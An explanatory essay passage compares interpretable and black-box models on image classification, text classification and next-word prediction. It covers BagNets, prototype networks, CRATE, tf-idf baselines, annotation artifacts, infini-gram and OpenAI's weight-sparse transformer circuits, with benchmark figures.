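The strongest image classifiers today are deep convolutional networks and *vision transformers*. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*, and updates each token over many layers using information from the others. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer trained on that dataset alone. The previous best results were 85.4% for transformers and 85.5% for convolutional networks.

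| | Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT and Fisher vectors | 2011 | | | 74.3% |
| Scattering, linear classifier | 2019 | | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering and sparse dictionary, linear classifier | 2019 | | 51.6% | 73.7% |
| Patch dictionary, linear classifier | 2021 | 86.9% | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 89.1% | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 2015 | | | 94.1% |
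| ViT-5 (transformer) | 2026 | | 86.0% | |

The patch dictionary trails ViT-5 by 50 percentage points on ImageNet, and the sparse dictionary trails it by 34. Both gaps are larger than any sensible equivalence margin. The comparison is a little unfair, because far more people have worked on deep networks, and because Thiry and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures and used few patches to save computing time. More patches would probably not have helped much, though, since going from 10,000 to 60,000 patches on CIFAR-10 added only 1.1 points.

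The gap in accuracy is smaller on CIFAR-10, but the patch method still makes more than four times as many errors as a small vision transformer. The patch method misclassifies 13.1% of the images. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) reports an error rate of 2.8% for the transformer, which had the advantage of training first on extra images from ImageNet.

### BagNets: adding up evidence from small patches

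Some researchers have tried to make part of a deep network readable instead of replacing the whole thing. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed a standard 50-layer convolutional network so that it sees only one small patch at a time. For each patch, their BagNet produces a score for every class. The score for the whole picture is the plain average:

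score for a class = average over all patches of g(patch)

BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. ResNet-152 reaches 94.1%, so the BagNet with larger patches made about twice as many errors.

A BagNet ignores where the patches are. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle. Such a model works surprisingly well, and they suggest that many ordinary networks also rely mostly on local details. When they scrambled pictures to break up the shapes but keep the textures, the top-5 accuracy of VGG-16, a well-known convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks depended more on how distant parts of a picture fit together.

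Averaging over patches shows exactly how much each one contributed, and some predictions relied on odd cues. The BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They classified one picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber at the top. Someone checking a medical classifier could look for similar mistakes, such as a prediction that depends on a label in the corner of a scan.

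But g is still a black box. Nobody could plot it like a curve in an EBM, even though the formula looks like an additive model, because in the larger BagNet g depends on 3,267 pixel values (33 × 33 × 3) that pass through a deep network. The reader learns that the fingers counted towards "tench" but not how the network recognised fingers, or what else it would mistake for them. Brendel and Bethge likewise use "interpretability" only for how the model combines the evidence from patches.

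### Prototype networks on bird photographs

Rudin's claim that transparent models can match black boxes on images rests largely on prototype networks. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, tested one on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. The prototype network was built on six standard convolutional networks, and each version was compared with the unmodified network. The results ranged from 2.9 points more accurate (78.0% against 75.1%) to 3.5 points less accurate (78.0% against 81.5%), and the prototype version was less accurate on four of the six. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks gave 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box, but combining three ordinary networks would presumably also improve their accuracy. On uncropped photographs, three combined prototype networks reached 80.8%, against 86.5% for the best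 black box in the paper's comparison. In every version, the features still come from a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and Brendel and Bethge object that two patches can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. The result is therefore a rough tie between two kinds of deep network and doesn't test a fully transparent classifier. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) still describes building truly interpretable models with comparable accuracy as an unresolved challenge.

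### CRATE: a transformer derived from an objective

Designers of ordinary transformers mostly find good layers by trial and error. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* instead derives each layer from a stated goal. Its model, CRATE (Coding RAte TransformEr), handles pictures as tokens like any vision transformer. Its layers should change the tokens, Z, so as to increase

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ × (number of non-zero values in Z)

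R(Z) estimates how many bits it would take to store all the tokens to a given precision, and it is large when the tokens are spread out in many directions. Rᶜ(Z) estimates the bits needed after projecting the tokens onto a set of learned *subspaces*, each with only a few dimensions. Raising the total should keep the tokens varied overall, but make them compact within each subspace and mostly zero. Each layer takes two steps towards this goal:

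1. It takes one step of gradient descent on Rᶜ, which should pull each token towards similar ones. After some approximations, the formula for this step becomes almost the same as *attention*, the operation that lets tokens draw on each other in ordinary transformers. One matrix does the work of three.
2. It takes one step of sparse coding, much like a single layer in the network by Zarka and colleagues. This sets many values to zero, and it replaces a larger block in the ordinary transformer.

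Training then finds the subspaces and dictionaries that classify the pictures best. These are the paper's top-1 accuracies on ImageNet:

| | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny (ordinary transformer) | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small (ordinary transformer) | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

The paper describes CRATE's performance as similar to that of an ordinary transformer with about as many parameters, which scored 1.6 points higher. The smallest ordinary transformer also beat the largest CRATE, though it had less than a tenth as many parameters. Making CRATE more than three times as large added only half a point.

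In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the sparse-coding step. They changed it in three ways and first trained each version on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs. The original design scored 68.5%. Making the dictionary four times as large raised accuracy by 5.3 points, using a separate dictionary to turn the sparse code back into tokens raised it by 2.0, and adding the result to the old tokens instead of replacing them raised it by 0.7. With smaller image patches, the Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model 85.1%.

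That is within one percentage point of ViT-5, although ViT-5 did not use the extra photographs. At the same patch size, the improved Base model scored 81.2%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary transformer. CRATE has therefore closed most of the gap, and it is far more accurate than any patch or scattering method.

The changes also made CRATE more like the transformer it was meant to explain. An ordinary transformer block multiplies the tokens by one matrix, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the old tokens. The improved sparse-coding step does the same and adds one round of correction. Yang and colleagues say that the changes keep the model mathematically interpretable. However, the original derivation used one dictionary both to make the code and to reverse it. The new version uses two separate dictionaries, so the output no longer has to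 resemble the tokens that went in.

### Whether a derived layer is readable

A derivation is useful to a reader only if the layers behave as derived. According to the 2023 paper, the tokens in trained models become more compact and sparser through most of the layers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents CRATE, reports the same pattern.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the first step. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms, and the derivation approximates each one by

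ln v ≈ (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)²

The version of the layer used in practice omits the first term. Moving v from 1.5 to 1.6 lowers the remaining term from −0.125 to −0.18, which counts as progress in this version, but it raises the true logarithm from 0.41 to 0.47. In a test on random data with attention steps alone, Rᶜ rose at every layer, which means the steps expanded the tokens they were designed to compress.

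The complete model behaved better, perhaps because the sparse-coding step also compresses. Before training, the overall objective improved through its first nine or so layers and then got worse. Training on CIFAR images made the objective worse at nearly every layer, even as the model learned to classify. The 2023 paper measured compactness and sparsity separately and left out R(Z), so these results don't strictly contradict it. But they do mean that the stated goal doesn't fully describe what a trained CRATE does.

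Similar objectives can also lead to different layers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, started from nearly the same objective as CRATE, but moved R(Z) into the training procedure and solved the rest by a different method. Their layers have no sparse-coding dictionary and about 31% fewer parameters. After training without labels, with only a linear classifier fitted on top, the new model scored 88.88% on CIFAR-10 and CRATE scored 89.18%.

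Even a perfect derivation would explain only the purpose of a layer. A reader would know that the layer pulls tokens towards certain subspaces, but not whether a particular subspace corresponds to fur, wheels or nothing we can name, because the subspaces depend on parameters learned in training. CRATE-Base has 22.8 million parameters. Gradient boosting also has a clear derivation, but people don't generally consider a thousand trees transparent for that reason.

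Some evidence suggests that CRATE's internal features are more meaningful than an ordinary transformer's. Yang and colleagues took models trained only to classify images and used their features to outline objects. CRATE's average precision was 1.0 out of 100, and the ordinary transformer's was 0.4. CRATE's features follow the shapes of objects somewhat better, but both scores are very low, and an outline shows where the model detected an object rather than how it classified it.

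## Classifying text with word counts and with neural networks

Simple models get more information from each input in text than in images, because a single word such as "mortgage" or "goalkeeper" can indicate what a document is about, while a single pixel indicates almost nothing about a photograph. Their accuracy on text depends largely on whether the task is to recognise a topic or to work out what a sentence means.

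### Word counts, word pairs and their limits

A *bag of words* describes a document by how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Most simple text classifiers rescale the counts by *tf-idf* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more influence:

tf-idf = (times the word occurs in this document) × ln(all documents / documents that contain the word)

If 800 of 1,000 film reviews contain "film" and 20 contain "dreadful", one use of "film" counts as 0.22 and one use of "dreadful" as 3.91. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), then multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. If "dreadful" has a weight of −0.5, one use lowers a review's score by about 2.

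A person can see what the model has learned by sorting the words by weight and looking at both ends of the list. The list may be too long to read in full. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), for example, describes a logistic regression with 162,152 words and word pairs. But a single document uses only a small fraction of them, so a person can still check an individual prediction.

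The reviews "not bad, quite good" and "not good, quite bad" contain the same four words, so any classifier that only counts words gives them the same score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words distinguishes them, because the first contains "not bad" and "quite good" while the second contains "not good" and "quite bad". Discarding very common words, as many programs do, can bring the problem back. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) keeps them because "not" or "without" can change the meaning of a security flaw report.

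Pairs also fail on a review such as "the trailer was good but the film was bad". Swapping "trailer" and "film" makes the review favourable but leaves the same eight pairs. Triples would separate the two, because only the first contains "film was bad". But lecture slides from UT Austin give the example "this movie was not really very enjoyable", where connecting "not" with "enjoyable" takes a sequence of four words.

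Longer sequences (*n-grams*, where n is the number of words) soon become too rare to learn from, which is also a problem for n-gram models that predict the next word. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, as Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word sequences in the training data occurred only once.

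### From word pairs to BERT

Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, found that adding word pairs consistently helped tell positive reviews from negative ones. Their best-known model first calculates how much more common each word or pair is in positive texts than in negative ones. If "dreadful" is ten times as common in negative reviews, its value is ln(0.1) = −2.3. A linear SVM uses these values as its inputs. According to *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis*, an attempt to reproduce the work, this model was 91.2% accurate on long film reviews from IMDB, while an ordinary SVM reached 89.2% with pairs and 87.0% without them. On one-sentence reviews, the new model reached only 79.4%.

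fastText, a program from Facebook, gives each word and word pair ten learned numbers, averages them over the document, and applies a linear classifier to the averages. Both steps are linear, so anyone can combine them into a table with one weight per phrase and class. (To save memory, some pairs share an entry.) Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, compared it with a convolutional network of up to 29 layers on eight large datasets. fastText was level or ahead on three and between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points behind on the other five. One pass through the largest dataset took it ten seconds, and the deepest network took seven hours.

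That near-tie did not last. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text by filling in missing words. A developer then *fine-tunes* it by training it further on labelled documents. Its attention layers process each word together with the words around it, so "good" after "not" has a different effect from "good" after "quite".

### Topics and opinions

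*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) collects scores on standard datasets, and its review now extends to May 2026. The table shows the percentage of documents classified correctly, with the best score of any method in the last column. DeBERTa is a refinement of BERT.

| | Task | Average words | Best linear model | DeBERTa | Best overall |
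|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | 8 news topics | 119 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| R52 | 52 news topics | 126 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| 20ng | 20 discussion groups | 551 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 92.7 |
| Ohsumed | 23 kinds of disease | 285 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| MR | positive or negative film review | 25 | 77.4 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

On the eight news topics, the accuracy gap is one point, although the linear model still makes twice as many mistakes. On the short film reviews, the gap is 15 points. (Scherp and colleagues could not check the 92.7 for 20ng, because its source code was unavailable. The next best score was 90.3.)

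Word counts usually work well for classifying long documents by topic, because these documents contain many relevant words and the classifier can still be right if a few are misleading. The medical abstracts in Ohsumed are an exception. The training set has only 3,357 of them, so many useful medical terms probably appear in it once or never, whereas a model like DeBERTa has already been trained on other text that contains them.

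Gradient boosting is usually more accurate than additive models on tabular data, but with tf-idf inputs, XGBoost was less accurate than a plain linear SVM on all five text datasets, by 12 points on the film reviews. The evidence in a text is spread over many words, and each small tree can use only a few of them.

In *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, Galke and Scherp (2021) tested how much BERT gains from word order by fine-tuning it without information about word positions. Its accuracy on the film reviews fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, compared with 76.3% for logistic regression. Word order therefore seems to account for about six points of BERT's ten-point lead, and its pretraining and greater flexibility for the other four. This may overstate the effect of word order, because BERT had relied on positions during pretraining. On the eight news topics, removing position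 information lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Emotions are also hard to detect from word counts. On Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, a neural network given only tf-idf values had an F1 of 40, and DeBERTa had 57. Sarcasm is hard to detect for a similar reason. In "Great, another sequel", the only word with a strong weight is probably "great", which counts as positive.

### Legal documents and neglected baselines

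Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, re-examined a legal benchmark whose creators had tested a linear SVM but paid it little attention. These are the best F1 scores for each kind of model, counting both teams' results:

| | Linear SVM | BERT and its variants |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases: violations found | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| European human rights cases: violations alleged | 76.1 | 80.4 |
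| US Supreme Court opinions | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| European Union laws | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Contract provisions | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Unfair terms of service | 95.4 | 96.0 |

The linear model leads on two datasets and is close on two more. However, 89% of the texts in the last dataset have no label, so a high score there is probably easy to get. The lead on European laws may come from a better cut-off for each label rather than from the model. Without that adjustment, the SVM scored 72.0, almost the same as the best BERT variant.

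Lin and colleagues also ran BERT as a hurried user might, without adapting it to long documents. By default, BERT processes only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a document, and many court cases are far longer. The benchmark's creators had instead divided each case into 64 segments and combined the results. On the first human rights task, the default version scored 61.9, more than six points below the SVM, after over five hours of training and tuning on four graphics processors. A user who hadn't tried the SVM might not have noticed the problem.

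Other researchers left out simple baselines. Galke and Scherp found that recent papers on the five datasets in the earlier table mostly compared graph-based neural networks with each other. They found no published scores for BERT on those datasets and hardly any for word-count models. When trained without access to the test documents, TextGCN, a well-known graph-based network, was less accurate than logistic regression on four of the five datasets.

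Comparisons sometimes understate the accuracy of the black-box model. Scherp and colleagues found a paper that reported only 76.1% accuracy for BERT on the film reviews, but they reached 86.9% with the same version. A linear SVM with word triples reaches 77.4%, so it could appear slightly better than BERT or almost ten points worse, depending on which BERT result is used.

### Large language models

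A large language model can classify a text from instructions and a few examples, without fine-tuning. Given 16 examples per class, GPT-3.5 was 89.2% accurate on the film reviews, far above any linear model. But it scored 91.6% on both sets of news topics, below a linear SVM trained on the full data (97.5% and 94.7%). News agencies have their own conventions for assigning topics, and a model can't learn many of them from a few examples. More elaborate prompting, with examples chosen by a fine-tuned network and a vote over several answers, raised the scores to 98.8% and 97.0%.

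Scherp and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model usually works better when there is enough labelled data. Their evidence comes largely from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so current models may well do better. Results also depend on the prompt. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tests more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, with prompts that name the categories but do not define them. It cautions that its comparison reflects those prompts rather than what each model can do.

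Linear models still outperform neural networks in some recent comparisons. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports 89.9% accuracy for tf-idf with logistic regression on 1,008 items from six tasks, against 84.2% for a fine-tuned neural network. By the paper's own account, the comparison is unfair, because each linear classifier trained on examples of its own task, while the network trained on a general collection that had no examples of one of the six. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), tf-idf scored highly on balanced data, but the language models Llama 2 and Mistral did best.

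### Using a language model to build a transparent one

Singh and colleagues published a fuller account of their method in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023). The idea behind their *Aug-imodels* is to use a language model while building a classifier and then discard it. The linear version, Aug-Linear, works as follows:

1. The program fine-tunes BERT on the labelled texts.
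2. It feeds each word and short phrase through BERT separately, which gives a list of numbers φ for each phrase.
3. It adds up the lists for all the phrases in a text and fits a single set of weights w to the totals.
4. It multiplies each phrase's list by w to get one number per phrase, and stores these numbers in a dictionary.

The score of a text is then

score = b + Σ w·φ(phrase)

To classify a new text, the program looks up the weights of its phrases and adds them. Ordinary n-gram models learn each phrase's weight separately, but here similar phrases have similar lists of numbers, so a rare phrase can get a sensible weight from common ones. "Not bad" gets a positive weight, although "not" and "bad" both have negative ones.

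These are the accuracies on four datasets. The last column shows how much of BERT's lead over tf-idf the method recovers.

| | Tf-idf | Aug-Linear | Fine-tuned BERT | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 84.9% | 92.8% | 98.0% | 60% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 49% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 39% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% | 7% |

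On average, Aug-Linear closes slightly less than half of the gap and remains about five points behind. It also beat GPT-3 on two of the datasets, but GPT-3 had no training examples, so that result is weak evidence of how accurate black boxes can be.

A person can read and change every weight in the finished dictionary, but can't see from it why BERT's numbers led to a particular weight. With phrases of up to three words, the dictionary for SST2 would have about 195,000 entries. A reader has to add the weights of overlapping entries, since a text with "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad". For words and pairs in SST2, the weights had a 0.63 correlation with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary model with word pairs.

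Aug-Tree applies the same idea to decision trees. When CART, a greedy tree-building program, splits on "dull", GPT-3 suggests similar phrases such as "dreary" and "lifeless", and the program keeps those that don't make the split worse. People rated the match between the added phrases and the original at 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. The trees were more accurate than ordinary ones but less accurate than the linear models.

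A user can also combine the two kinds of model by sending only the uncertain cases to BERT. When Aug-Linear classified the half of the texts for which its confidence was highest, those predictions were fully transparent and average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses a language model to write yes/no questions about a text and a logistic regression to add up the weighted answers. People can read the questions and weights, but the language model has to answer the questions for every new text, so only the last step is transparent, as with prototype networks for images.

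### Benchmarks with surface cues

It should be nearly impossible to tell from word counts whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, workers saw a caption, the *premise*, and wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". A linear model that counts words adds the same amount for the premise whichever of the three sentences is paired with it, so the premise can't help the model tell them apart.

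Yet Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that fastText classified 67.0% of the SNLI test sentences correctly without seeing the premise, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. The workers who wrote the sentences had habits that hinted at the answer. They often used "nobody" or "sleeping" in sentences meant to be false, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in sentences meant to be true, and a purpose or cause in sentences meant to be only possible. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that ignored the premise did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of ten such datasets.

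Neural networks had probably learned the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested was 86.5% accurate overall, 93.4% on the sentences that fastText got right and 72.7% on the others. Some of that drop would occur without any cues, because the sentences that fastText got wrong probably include more ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Some cues are also legitimate, because a description of a dog does imply that an animal is present.

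Both scores therefore overstate the models' ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. fastText never saw the premise, so its 67% is no evidence of reasoning about it, and the network would score below 86.5% on sentences written without these habits. The 19.5-point gap between the scores probably understates the difference in that ability. Scherp and colleagues warn that the training data of large language models may include the test texts and answers, which would give those models a further advantage.

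When word counts nearly match a neural network, the task may really depend on vocabulary, as topic labels do, or the dataset may contain accidental cues. *Forgotten Words* (2026), on detecting dementia from speech, uses tf-idf partly to measure how much of the signal is in individual words. Testing on texts from another source helps to distinguish the two explanations. In *Baszta* (2026), which classifies harmful Polish text, tf-idf with logistic regression scored 0.868 and a fine-tuned transformer 0.911, averaged over the categories. On a separate collection, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. The gap barely changed, but much of what both models had learned evidently applied only to the original dataset.

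## Predicting the next word: n-gram tables and weight-sparse transformers

A *language model* predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Most chatbots write this way, adding one word or part of a word at a time. The model has to choose among tens of thousands of possibilities, while a classifier that counts words chooses among only a few labels.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of a language model's accuracy is *perplexity*. *The Word and the Way* (2026) defines it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a test text, adjusted for the text's length:

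perplexity = (1 / probability of the text)^(1 / number of words)

Suppose a text continues "She poured a cup" with "of hot tea", and a model gives those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is also e raised to the power of the average log loss. Lower is better, and it is infinite if the model gives any word in the text a probability of zero.

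Perplexities are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text and divide it into the same tokens. A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee correct output. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model copying a string of zeros and ones can have almost perfect perplexity even when its copy is wrong. For example, if a model gives the correct value a probability of 1 for 999 digits and 0.4 for one other digit, its perplexity is 1.001, but its most likely output contains a mistake.

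### Counting word sequences

An *n-gram model* predicts the next word by counting sequences of n words in a large collection of text. If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" occurs 300 times, a 4-gram model gives "tea" a 30% probability after "a cup of". Anyone with the table of counts can check the prediction.

The simple version gives a probability of zero to any sequence missing from the training text. One remedy is *backoff*. If the four-word sequence never occurs, the program drops the earliest word and looks up the last three, then the last two. It also has to lower the other probabilities slightly so that the total doesn't exceed 100%.

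*Kneser–Ney smoothing*, for many years the standard method, combines long and short sequences more carefully. It subtracts a fixed amount d from every count and shares the freed probability among all words. For a model that looks at only one previous word, the formula is

P(next word) = max(count of the pair − d, 0) / count of the previous word + s × v

Here s is the freed share, and v is the number of different words that come before the next word in the training text, divided by the number of different word pairs in the whole text. Suppose "drank" occurs 100 times, followed by "tea" 60 times, "coffee" 35 times and "cocoa" five times. With d at 0.75, the program frees 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 of the 100 occurrences, so s is 2.25%. "Aires" nearly always follows "Buenos", so it gets almost none of the 2.25%, even if it is common in the text. "Water" gets much more because it follows many different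 words. For longer sequences, the program repeats this step at each length.

Smoothing cannot supply the missing sequences, however. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-word sequences. A trillion words of text contain at most a trillion of them, which is fewer than one in every 300 billion possible sequences. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary sentences that nobody happened to write. Storing the sequences that do occur is also hard. According to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a table of five-token sequences from 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes.

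Neural networks overtook n-gram tables in the 2010s. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a 2013 collection of news text, a five-word n-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing had a perplexity of about 68. By 2016, before the transformer was introduced, Google researchers had reached 30 with a single neural network and about 24 by averaging several.

That gap limits the argument that noise makes transparent and black-box models equally accurate. Next-word prediction is noisy, since several words could follow almost any phrase, yet the n-gram table is still much less accurate than the black-box model. A useful clue may be 50 words back, and its meaning depends on the words around it, so a model has to combine words in ways that counting short sequences can't capture.

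### Infini-gram

Liu and colleagues removed the limit on n. Their model, infini-gram, finds the longest run of text leading up to the current position that also occurs in the training data. If the last 15 tokens occur there but the last 16 don't, it uses the 15. If those 15 tokens occur four times, followed by "river" three times and "road" once, the model gives "river" a probability of 75%.

A table of all these sequences would be too large to store, so the program uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text, sorted by the tokens that follow it. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the arrays cover five trillion tokens in total.

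Infini-gram's accuracy was measured using 360 billion tokens of training text, after documents that overlapped heavily with the test text were removed. It gave the actual next token a probability above 50% for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When infini-gram could match at least 15 previous tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

Some of those successes are easy, such as finishing "hippopotamus" after the first few letters or completing a common phrase. The model was worse at recalling facts, such as which name comes next. Liu and colleagues did not calculate its perplexity, which could be infinite because the model gives many tokens a probability of zero. They mixed it with neural networks instead:

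P(next token) = λ × P(infini-gram) + (1 − λ) × P(neural network)

They chose λ on separate text, with a higher value allowed when the training data contained only one possible continuation. These are the perplexities on test text:

| | Neural network alone | With infini-gram |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.86 | 13.58 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.42 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 3.95 |

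(GPT-2 and Llama-2 divide text differently, so their rows aren't comparable.) The 13-billion-parameter network with the counts added beat the 70-billion-parameter network without them. The counts evidently contain information that even a large network of that period had not learned. But the combined model can be worse at writing text, because infini-gram sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token and the network then goes off topic. The team concluded that the combined model was not ready to replace neural language models.

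A reader can see the passage that infini-gram matched, the counts, and the source documents, so each prediction is easy to check. But the model, like nearest neighbours, consists of all its training data, and five trillion tokens is too much for anyone to read.

### Searching the current document

An n-gram table also ignores most of the document it is completing. If a story mentions "Professor Okafor" once, the next word after a later "Professor" is probably "Okafor", even if that name never occurs in the training data. Transformers learn to make this prediction with *induction heads*, pairs of attention layers that search the earlier text for a matching pattern and copy the token that followed it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that such a circuit can give weight to partial matches as well as exact ones, much as smoothing does in an n-gram model.

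Researchers have built this search into models by hand. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) added n-gram versions of induction heads to several neural networks, which lowered a transformer's perplexity by 6.7%. Induction-Gram (2024) adds a hand-built induction head to infini-gram, and its next-word accuracy was up to 26 percentage points higher than earlier interpretable models achieved. It can show which earlier phrase it copied from, but it uses a small neural network to identify similar phrases, and that step remains hard to follow.

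### Training a transformer with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself easier to understand. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit affects thousands of others. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

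The models also contain a full n-gram table of two-token sequences, which adds its scores directly to the output. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens often follow which.

To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers look for its *circuit*, the smallest part that can do the task alone. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program learns an on/off switch for every *node*, such as a neuron or an attention channel. A switched-off node keeps its average value whatever the input. The program minimises

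task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets the penalty for each extra node. The circuit must reach a log loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense model with the same loss on its training task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections:

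1. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. That signal raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

A person can follow every step of the circuit, but only for this task. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between the parts described here and the rest of the model.

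Predicting a model's mistakes is a better test of understanding. Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal. The full model did start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a related method.

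### The cost of sparsity

In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Gao and colleagues improved both at once by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, because this allowed more possible connections between its parts. But they found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

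Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. Part of the reason is hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Better software could narrow the difference, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

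They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal signals. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to choose the other mark. If this works for more complicated behaviour, sparse models could help explain black boxes without matching their accuracy.

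### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may not use the same method as the full model. A replication in February 2026 tested this with transformers trained on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. It also found serious problems with the way of extracting them:

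- The pruning program found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. A sensible task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about ten.
- Some nodes changed their role. One that indicated the sex of the first person in the pruned circuit did not do so in the full model.
- In sentences such as "When Leo fell, Mia helped", the next word should be "him", because Leo is male. The program saw only examples with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of Mia's sex. Many circuits did that and failed when both people had the same sex. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have used a different method.

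The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Using zeros gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so the results may exaggerate the problem in OpenAI's circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method rather than against sparse training itself.

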